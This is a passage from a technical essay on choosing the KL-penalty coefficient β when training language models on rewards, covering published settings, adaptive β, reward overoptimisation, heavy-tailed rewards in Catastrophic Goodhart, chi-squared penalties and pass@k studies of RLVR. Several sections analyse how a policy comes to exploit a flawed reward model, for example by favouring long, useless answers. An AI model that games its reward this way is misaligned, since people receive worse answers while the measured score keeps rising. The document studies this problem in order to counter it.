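Published values of β range from 0.5 down to zero. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 as their default for direct preference optimisation and 0.5 for summarisation, with almost no tuning. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used 0.02 to train InstructGPT, after finding the best results between 0.01 and 0.02 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001 and remarked that such a small penalty might be unnecessary (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

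Meta's *Llama 2* report (2023) sets the KL penalty coefficient, which acts as the temperature, to 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses 0.1 for direct preference optimisation. DeepSeek used 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 0.001 for the reasoning model R1-Zero (2025). The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models without a penalty in late 2025. When these reports give a reason for their choice, it is usually that the model scored well or that training remained stable.

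The values of β are hard to compare because the rewards have different units. Meta rescaled the Llama 2 rewards before applying the penalty. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With a 1-or-0 verifier, that standard deviation is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time, but 0.1 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. A nominal β of 0.001 is then equivalent to a β of 0.0005 with unscaled rewards on the first problem and 0.0001 on the second.

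Rewards fitted to human comparisons have a usable unit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a response that scores one point higher with odds of e to 1. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reference odds of the higher-scoring response over the other by the same factor, e. At β = 0.1 the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and at β = 0.02 it is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Real training stops well short of such extremes, so at these settings the length of training and the step size may constrain the model more than β does.

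### Letting β adapt

Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix how far the model should move and let β follow. Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence at a target with a simple controller. After each batch, it computes the relative error,

e = (measured divergence − target) / target,

limits e to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1e. If the model has drifted too far, β rises by up to 2% per batch, and if the model is too close to its reference, β falls by up to 2%.

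A divergence target, measured in nats, doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leads the controller to a β ten times as large and the same final model. In the three-response example, a target of 0.3 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.44. But the controller enforces the target as a minimum as well as a maximum. If the reference model already gives the helpful response 99% of the time, always giving it moves the model by only 0.01 nats. On such prompts, a controller set to 0.3 nats would keep cutting β without ever reaching the target, magnifying every small error in the reward.

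Other methods adjust β to the data. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) raises β for batches where the current model already separates preferred responses widely from rejected ones, and lowers it for batches of close pairs. The aim is to learn more from informative comparisons and less from outliers. The resulting model has no single temperature, so the odds form with one β no longer describes it.

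### What would make a value of β right?

Coverage makes sense for the reward model but not for responses, because there is no true response for a region to contain. To the extent that people share a stable target, their comparisons are repeated data about it, so developers could resample the comparisons and check whether the reward model's uncertainty about each reward is realistic. The cautious rule for uncertain rewards depends on realistic uncertainty, but it also includes β, so someone still has to choose β.

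Information matching translates no better. Holmes and Walker derive how far a distribution should move from its starting point from what a correct model would have learned. A divergence target also sets that distance, but developers pick it by hand.

The criterion behind SafeBayes scores a random draw from the posterior on data the posterior has not yet used. It also suits a deployed assistant, whose responses are random draws. A developer can train models at several values of β, sample a response from each to new prompts, and ask people which they prefer. Fresh judgements are needed because the tilted model's average reward always rises as β falls, at a rate given by the variance of the reward, so a developer who scored the models with the training reward would always choose the smallest β available. If people prefer a model trained with a larger β, either the reward differs from what they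 want or training at the smaller β went wrong.

Average preference is a poor measure of rare harms. If none of a thousand sampled responses is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At β = 1, the harmful response in the three-response example has a probability of 0.18%, so a sample of a thousand would miss it about one time in six.

A developer could instead set a ceiling on the rate of harmful output and solve for β. In the example, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 requires a β of at most about 0.27, and 1 in a million requires at most about 0.21. The calculation is easy because the reference probabilities and rewards are known and the reward correctly scores the harmful response lower. It also assumes that training reaches the tilted distribution. To confirm the 1-in-100,000 rate by sampling alone, the developer would need about 300,000 responses with none harmful.

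The ceiling is a reason to choose a smaller β, while statistical advice about misspecification favors a larger one. A small β corresponds to a large η, and SafeBayes restricts η to values of 1 or less. If developers regard the reward as a flawed summary of what people want and follow that advice, they would choose a β near or above 1 in Bradley–Terry units, many times the values in most published recipes.

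That advice is cautious only if the prior is safe to fall back on. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) had to set η before seeing any data, as developers set β before training. They note that few methods exist for doing this, and they chose by judgement. When half the observations might be outliers, they used 0.2, which helped with corrupted data but slowed learning when the data were clean. When the prior was far from the truth, they used 1, because a lower value could leave the analysis stuck near the bad prior. A developer with a flawed reward and a reference model that sometimes produces harmful text has both problems. In the three-response example, where the reward is sound, raising β from 0.25 to 1 seems cautious but makes the harmful response about 330 times as likely.

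## What happens when the reward is wrong?

A reward that misjudges responses is a misspecified loss. As β falls, the tilted distribution concentrates on the wrong responses, much as the misspecified logistic model in Wu and Martin's simulations converged on the wrong cutoff.

Write the reward used in training as the true reward plus an error, r = r* + e. Apart from rescaling, the tilted distribution is then

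π0 × exp(r*/β) × exp(e/β).

A model trained on a wrong reward has the correct tilt plus a second tilt towards whatever the reward model overrates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss of true reward depends on the factor exp(e/β), where e is the reward model's error. For an overrated response, this factor grows rapidly as β falls.

Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a weak one 49% of the time, and a long, useless one 1% of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, but the reward model overrates length and scores the long answer at 1.5.

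| β | Good | Weak | Long | Average measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 72% | 26% | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.33 | 88% | 4% | 8% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0% | 75% | 1.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% | 1.50 |

The average true reward equals the share of good answers. It peaks at a β of about 0.33 and then collapses, while the measured reward keeps rising. Researchers call this decline reward overoptimisation.

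### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

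With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the second formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model.

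Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no explicit KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at each divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. The model followed the same gold-score curve but stopped earlier on it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, but it is what we would expect from the formula, because the tilt gives the highest measured reward for its divergence and treats r* and e identically.

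Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) related the peak to the amount of data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on new prompts. This peak rose roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80%. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M.

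They also tested the tilt itself by weighting 8,192 reference responses per prompt by exp(r/β), and the fit was almost the same. So the target distribution, like best-of-N, improves slowly with data.

Their explanation assumes that rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

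σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. The data therefore support a divergence of about log(pM) nats, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more.

This also suggests a value for β. If rewards are normally distributed, a tilt has a divergence of σ²/(2β²), which equals log(pM) when β = σ/√(2 log(pM)). If every comparison is relevant (p = 1), this β is 0.28σ for 600 comparisons and 0.20σ for 300,000. Developers could calculate it before training, which most statistical methods for choosing η don't allow, but they would have to estimate p and assume that rewards are normally distributed.

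In the theory, the ideal proxy is the posterior mean of the reward, meaning its expected value given the comparisons. For any policy, the average of this proxy equals the expected true reward, so optimising it too hard would move the policy further from the prior than is worthwhile but would not lower the expected true reward. A decline in true reward like the one Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires a proxy that is not a correct posterior mean.

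### When errors do no harm

Suppose the reward model's error is independent of the true reward among the reference model's responses. Tilting towards the error then doesn't affect the tilt towards the true reward, so the average true reward is the same as it would be with a perfect reward model at the same β. The error only adds to the divergence from the reference model. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the divergence comes from selecting for error.

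Gao and colleagues similarly reason that with independent normal noise, the gold score would have kept rising. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which a rule such as "longer is better" no longer holds.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that errors can do harm even if they average zero at every level of quality. In its example, the true reward follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact except when the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with a larger spread. Hard optimisation picks responses from this noisy range, so the true reward can't grow without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a higher true reward still makes a response within the noisy range more likely to be picked.

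### The tail condition

The tilted distribution exists only if Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, is finite. That depends on how quickly responses become rarer as their reward increases.

| Chance of a reward above t, for large t | Z is finite for |
|---|---|
| Falls like a bell curve | every β |
| exp(−t/s) | β above s |
| 1/t³ | no β |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, as in the last row. A model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so Z is always finite. The condition still matters in practice if rewards follow a heavy-tailed pattern over the range that training can reach.

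Many statistical losses avoid this problem because they have a minimum. For example, if the loss is the distance between a proposed and an observed income, it is never below zero, so exp(−η × loss) never exceeds 1. A reward with no maximum corresponds to a loss with no minimum.

Guarantees for Gibbs posteriors impose a similar condition on the data. PAC-Bayes proofs use the inequality

average of f under the posterior ≤ KL(posterior, prior) + log(average of exp(f) under the prior),

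where f is a multiple of the gap between expected and observed loss. If the last average is infinite, the bound is useless. Catoni's bounds for classification avoid this because the loss for each prediction is 0 or 1, but a theory of unbounded losses has to assume something about their tails. Aouad and colleagues obtain the limit σ√(2K) from the same inequality, with a multiple of the reward as f.

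### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain any amount of it with a divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t. The average measured reward then rises by about c or more. If q(t) is the reference probability of scoring above t, the divergence is roughly

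(c/t) × log((c/t)/q(t)), which is less than c × (−log q(t))/t.

For a heavy tail, −log q(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose a response from the pretrained model scores above t with probability q(t) = 1/t³. A policy that scores above one million once in 100,000 responses raises the average reward by 15, with a KL divergence from the pretrained model of about 0.0003 nats. A policy that scores above one billion once in a million responses raises the average by 1,500, with a divergence of only 0.00005 nats. If rewards were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by at most 0.024 standard deviations.

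If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can't change its average much, so these policies are hardly better than the reference model. They also make the training objective unbounded at every β, so it has no optimum. But Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also score highly. Training could instead increase both reward and divergence, perhaps with some improvement in true quality.

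"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two actual reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. Pythia's rewards for 30,000 random token sequences looked approximately normally distributed. So did Starling's for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat, but its rewards for random sequences were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-reward text also found no way to raise the average reward much with only a small increase in KL divergence. Using the search's best result 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 and add about 13 nats of KL divergence.

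The tests therefore favoured light tails, so the catastrophic result probably doesn't apply to these two models. But samples of this size reveal little about responses rarer than one in tens of thousands, and the construction relies on far rarer ones. Ordinary overoptimisation can also still occur with light tails if errors depend on quality.

Bounding the reward removes the catastrophic case. If rewards span a range R, Z is finite at every β, and a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most R√(K/2). At 0.0003 nats, that is about 1% of the range. But bounding can itself make the reward wrong. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If developers clip its rewards, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. A bound also doesn't correct the ranking of responses, so the long answer in the earlier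 table is still the most probable at small β.

### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak and propose adding the chi-squared divergence. With half the usual chi-squared divergence as the only penalty, the optimum is

π(y) = π0(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above λ, not exponentially. If rewards span a range R, the multiplier is at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for the tilt. For a range of 1.5 and a β of 0.1, these limits are 16 and 3.3 million.

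The penalty is suited to reward errors because the average size of the error under the new policy is at most

√(average squared probability ratio) × √(average squared error),

with both averages taken over the reference model's responses. Training the reward model on those responses reduces the second factor, and the chi-squared penalty limits the first.

In the example with the long answer, the chi-squared policy gives the good answer 93% of the time at β = 0.1, compared with 25% for the tilt. But equal values of β don't mean equal caution under different penalties. When each policy uses its best β, which is a fairer comparison, the chi-squared policy gives the good answer 97% of the time and the tilt 88%. At a β of 0.005 or less, however, the chi-squared policy gives only the long answer.

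The policy is no longer a Gibbs posterior, so the odds form fails. A pure chi-squared penalty can also reduce a response's probability to exactly zero. Huang, Zhan and colleagues keep a KL term to prevent this, and the term also lets them implement the penalty by changing one line of direct preference optimisation. They prove that, given enough comparisons, the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that the reference model covers well. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards and worsens exponentially as their range grows.

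*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the chi-squared penalty when generating responses. The paper proves that best-of-N can lose true reward in proportion to √N times the reward model's typical error. Its alternative method estimates λ from one sample of responses, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability proportional to max(0, r − λ). In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, but the new method's did not fall.

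Both papers describe the penalty as pessimism, because it discourages relying on high scores where the reference model provides little data. Hahami and colleagues' cautious rule has the same aim but needs an estimate of each reward's variance. Averaging several reward models is simpler. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that for bounded rewards, the expected loss from errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n with n models, so using a hundred models instead of one reduces the bound to a tenth. Their proof assumes that the models are right on average, so it doesn't apply if they all overrate long responses.

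### Tempering the prior as well

Another option is to change how much the reference model counts. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise its probabilities to a power α before applying the tilt:

π(y) ∝ π0(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β).

In the earlier example at β = 0.1, setting α to 2 raises the share of good answers from 25% to 94%. As with a low sampling temperature, this helps only because the overrated answer is rare in the reference model.

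SLOP, short for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool", extends the formula to several language models and reward models by adding their log-probabilities and rewards, each with its own weight, which can be negative. Wang and colleagues sample responses to a small set of questions with known answers, then adjust the weights to increase expected accuracy on those questions.

The first test used multiple-choice science questions with images and an artificial reward whose accuracy could be set. The reference model alone answered 63.4% of the questions correctly. The calibrated combination generally did better than either the reference model or the reward alone. When the reward's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so a higher reward counted against an answer.

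In the second test, one of four small language models generated candidate answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and all four scored them. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for 20 to 200 candidates per problem. The best-of-N column uses whichever scoring rule did best.

| Generating model | One sample | Best-of-N | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
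| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Best-of-N also achieved most of the improvement over a single sample, and with 1,119 test problems the smallest differences could be noise. When Gemma generated the answers, calibration gave Gemma's own score a weight of −0.04 and Phi-3.5's a weight of 33.9, so the gain came largely from having a stronger model judge a weaker model's answers.

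Calibration also requires a trustworthy score for every sampled response. Wang and colleagues could check mathematics answers automatically, but they leave safety objectives to future work. Calibration can also miss rare responses that the reward overrates. If the reference model gives such a response once in a million tries, 200 samples for each of 200 questions have only about a 4% chance of including it.

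## What can a posterior not correct in its prior?

Even a correct reward can't fix every fault in the reference model. The reward tilt can't give probability to a response that has none under the reference model, and with a finite reward and β above zero, it can't reduce any other response's probability to zero.

Exact zeros are rare inside a language model. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), the usual formula for next-token probabilities gives every token, and so every finite response, a probability above zero. Zeros mostly come from the sampler. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps only the most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%, so a response that needs any other token can never appear.

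Tilting can make an unwanted response very unlikely, but it cannot reduce its probability to exactly zero. Dymetman shows that with a 1-or-0 verifier, the reverse KL divergence from the tilted model to the reference model conditioned on being correct is infinite at every β above zero, because the tilted model still gives some wrong answers. In practice, how small the probability of a wrong answer is matters more than whether it is exactly zero. If the reference model is right half the time and β is 0.05, the tilted model is wrong about twice in a billion responses, which users would hardly notice.

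### When data overcome a prior

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if it puts nearly all its probability close to the truth as observations accumulate. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) describes a classic result that Doob proved in 1949. Under mild conditions and with independent observations, the posterior is consistent for every possible truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero. That set can be large. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives the extreme case of a prior with all its probability on a single value. The theorem still applies, but the posterior is wrong whenever the truth is any other value.

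Schwartz showed in 1965 that the posterior concentrates around a particular true distribution as data accumulates if two conditions hold. The prior must give some probability to distributions within any KL divergence of the truth, however small, and statistical tests must be able to tell the truth apart from distributions further away. The amount of prior probability near the truth then affects how much data the posterior needs, but not where it ends up.

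These conditions are easy to meet for a coin with an unknown chance of heads, because a prior spread over all values from 0 to 1 is enough. They are harder to meet when the unknown is a whole distribution. In 1963, Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every ordinary neighbourhood of the truth, yet its posterior converges on a wrong distribution. Schwartz's condition fails there because two distributions can agree on the common outcomes and still have a large KL divergence due to the rare ones. In *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986), Diaconis and Freedman found a failure with a prior that statisticians use in practice. They estimated the centre of a set of measurements without assuming a shape for the errors. For some error distributions, the posterior keeps switching between two wrong centres, however many measurements are added.

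Freedman also proved that such failures are typical, in a topological sense, for unknown distributions. Many statisticians took this as a reason to avoid Bayesian methods in such problems. Kleijn argues that the result shows only that the prior must satisfy a condition, which Schwartz had already supplied.

### A wrong prior and a wrong model

A wrong prior gives the candidates bad weights, which is different from a wrong model, where none of the candidates is true. Suppose someone in the coin example thought the chance of drawing the two-headed coin was one in a million instead of one in ten. They would need a few extra tosses to make up for the bad prior, but each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so 20 heads in a row would bring the odds to about even.

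Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the prior allows only a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time. No number of tosses can lead the posterior to the true value. Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This divergence is 0.082 nats for the fair coin and 0.154 nats for the other. After 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the fair coin are typically about 1,260 to 1, so the posterior is nearly certain that the coin is fair, even though it isn't.

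Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended this result to models with infinitely many unknowns. They also showed that the posterior converges faster when the prior puts more probability near the best candidate and when the model is simpler. A wrong model can still give the right answer to a particular question. In one of their examples, an analyst fits a curve assuming normally distributed errors, and the posterior converges to the true curve even if the errors have a different distribution.

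In a reward tilt, the reward acts as the statistical model and the reference model as the prior. A reward that ranks responses wrongly leads to confident mistakes, like the missing coin. A reference model can also be at fault, by making good responses too rare. In ordinary statistics more data would correct this, but a reward tilt has no equivalent remedy.

### Why the reference model does not wash out

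By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the posterior odds between two candidates is

log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios of n observations.

The sum grows with n while the prior term stays the same, so the prior eventually hardly matters, or "washes out", as statisticians say. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) concludes that if two people with different priors see the same data, and Doob's theorem applies to both, their beliefs converge.

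In a reward tilt, the log odds between two answers are their log odds under the reference model plus the reward gap divided by β, and neither term keeps growing as more comparisons are collected. Suppose the reference model almost always gives the same wrong answer to a question and gives the correct answer, in any wording, with total probability e⁻³⁰. The reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one.

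| β | Reward gap / β | Log odds of the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | −10 | correct once in 22,000 responses |
| 0.033 | 30 | 0 | correct half the time |
| 0.02 | 50 | 20 | wrong twice in a billion responses |

At β = 0.05, the tilted model almost always gives an answer that everyone knows is wrong, because the training objective penalizes divergence from the prior. Always giving the correct answer would mean a divergence of 30 nats and a penalty of 1.5, which is more than the reward for being correct. At β = 0.02, the penalty would be only 0.6.

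Lowering β therefore works in theory, but it also magnifies errors in the reward, and training can reward the correct answer only after sampling it. A program that sampled a thousand responses per second would need about 340 years, on average, to produce one with probability e⁻³⁰. A real training run on this question would never encounter the correct answer, even though the ideal model gives it nearly every time. Training could succeed only if something the network learned from other questions made the answer more likely.

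### Checking for conflict between prior and data

Statisticians can check whether a prior was badly placed. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, proposed working out which data the prior and model together predict, then asking how unusual the actual data are. Suppose the prior for an unknown quantity is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 25 measurements, each with a standard error of 1, average 5. The predicted average has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.02, so an average at least this far from 0 had about a one-in-a-million chance. The posterior, with mean 4.8 and standard deviation 0.2, doesn't show that anything is wrong.

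Box's check can fail because of a bad prior or a bad model. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) test for these separately. They first check the model using features of the data that don't depend on the unknown quantity, such as the scatter of the measurements around their average. If the model passes, they check the prior using a summary of the data, here the average, that contains all the information about the unknown quantity.

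A developer could follow the same order with a reward and a reference model. The first step is to score some responses of known quality, to see whether the reward ranks them correctly. The second is to ask how often the reference model produces a response as good as the known good ones. With a 1-or-0 verifier, this is the success rate c. The β needed to raise it to a target rate μ satisfies

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(c/(1 − c)).

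Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 99% requires a β of 0.087. In the example where the initial probability is e⁻³⁰, reaching 99% requires a β of 0.029. The prior and the reward conflict if the necessary β is smaller than the developer can safely use, given the likely errors in the reward.

Small success rates are hard to measure, however. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a model fails 8,192 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the model would fail all 8,192 attempts 44% of the time, so sampling often can't distinguish that rate from e⁻³⁰.

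Another option is to compute the probability of a known solution under the reference model. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, which is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty and rises as the tokens become less likely. Wu and colleagues measured it for solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4 to problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The average was 1.70 for problems that the original model solved and a reward-trained version did not, and 8.76 for problems that neither solved. The comparison is informative, but it doesn't measure the success rate. At a perplexity of 1.70, a particular solution of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about e⁻⁵³⁰. The model can still solve the problem because a correct solution can be written in an enormous number of other ways.

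### Does reward training reach new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can find solutions that the base model could not reach in practice. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, this chance is 1% at k = 1 and 92% at k = 256. Pass@k therefore measures reliability when k is small and how many problems the model can solve at all when k is large.

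Yue and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| | Before training | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems, pass@1 | 9.9% | 42.5% |
| Training problems, pass@256 | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New problems, pass@1 | 10.2% | 28.3% |
| New problems, pass@256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |

They found the same pattern in publicly released models for mathematics and programming, and in a model they trained on geometry problems with images. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model gave at least one valid solution to five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model did so for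 four of six. They concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

The fall in pass@256 on the training problems does not come from a limit in the prior, because the ideal tilt never lowers the chance of at least one success. Yue and colleagues trained without a KL penalty in these runs, so the tilted distribution was not the target. When they added a penalty with coefficient 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower, the opposite of what the ideal tilt would do.

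Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the loss by assuming that a model applies the same mix of strategies to every problem. Suppose algebra always works on 70% of problems and never on the other 30%, and geometry does the reverse. A model that picks each method half the time solves 50% of problems in one attempt and 99.6% within eight attempts. If training makes it choose algebra 90% of the time, it solves 66% in one attempt but only 87% within eight. Liu proves that if every strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) makes at least one problem harder to solve.

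A model that recognises geometry problems can avoid this trade-off. Liu also proves that a model need not lose anything if it can adjust its strategy separately for each problem. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of solvable problems, but the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so it can't show whether training creates new strategies.

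### Gains, losses and the number of attempts

Wu and colleagues separately counted the questions a model gained and lost the ability to solve after training, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Their main test was ProRL, a long training run that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and periodically reset its reference. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model never solved and failed on 175 that the original had solved. Losses also outnumbered gains for every other model in their main comparison.

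Whether an ability looks new depends on how many attempts the models are given. On one set of dice puzzles, the original model solved none at the first attempt, 54% within 2,048 attempts and all of them within 8,192. ProRL solved all of them within 32 attempts. In a study that stopped at 2,048 attempts, nearly half of these puzzles would have looked like ones that only ProRL could solve. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

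A reward tilt could produce even those gains. At β = 0.1, the ideal tilt raises a success rate of 0.037%, the highest consistent with 8,192 failures, to 89%. Training may therefore have solved new problems without going beyond the prior, and the prior may not be what made it lose others.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the overall decline hides real progress. Training programs often sample only eight responses per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the problem probably already counts as solved at k = 256, so further training on it can't improve pass@256 but can still reduce variety. In their runs, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems with no success in eight samples raised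 pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks.

They then developed a method that concentrates on problems with few or no successes. The table compares its pass@256 with that of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
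| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method clearly prevents the loss of problems that the base model could already solve. The evidence that it helps solve new problems is much weaker, because it comes mostly from AIME 2025, where 10 percentage points is three problems out of 30. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that its own method's advantage came mostly from preventing such losses.

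Two other papers examine what the reward contributes. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared rewarding correct answers with rewarding outputs that were already likely under the base model. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, rewarding correct answers brought accuracy to 66.9%, while with the other reward accuracy peaked at about 63.5% and then collapsed to 19.6%. The correctness reward therefore supplies information that the prior lacks, but these single-attempt scores don't measure reach. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) concludes that training improves arithmetic by changing the distribution of outputs, not the network's internal representations of errors.

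The clearest gains in the range of problems a model can solve come from changing the prior. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO compares each response with the group average, so the model learns nothing from the reward when every sampled response to a problem fails. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied GRPO. Across five models of seven or eight billion parameters, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

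Wu and colleagues also found that demonstrations can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They trained the same base model on the same data set with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 63.2% to 66.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55.1%. With a single attempt, reinforcement learning did better, scoring 40.8% against 36.0%. All these comparisons used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about what much larger training runs can find.

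## How much of a harmful mode does the reward remove?

A reference model can also make harmful responses too common. A reward that scores them lower partly corrects this, and the tilt formula gives the size of the correction. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues asked whether reward training teaches a model new skills or only focuses it on some of its existing behaviours. They called the question "perhaps ill-defined", but it becomes precise if we write the prior as a mixture of modes.

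### The new weight of each mode

Suppose that for a given prompt the reference model is a mixture,

π0(y) = w1 × π1(y) + w2 × π2(y) + …,

where w1 is the weight of the first mode and π1 is that mode's distribution over responses. The reward tilt multiplies every term by exp(r(y)/β). If Zk is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses of mode k, that mode's products add up to wk × Zk. After rescaling,

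new weight of mode k = wk × Zk / (w1 × Z1 + w2 × Z2 + …).

For example, suppose a harmful mode starts with a weight of 0.01, and its responses all earn a reward of 0 while all other responses earn 1. Its weight falls to about 0.000185 at β = 0.25 and 0.00000046 at β = 0.1.

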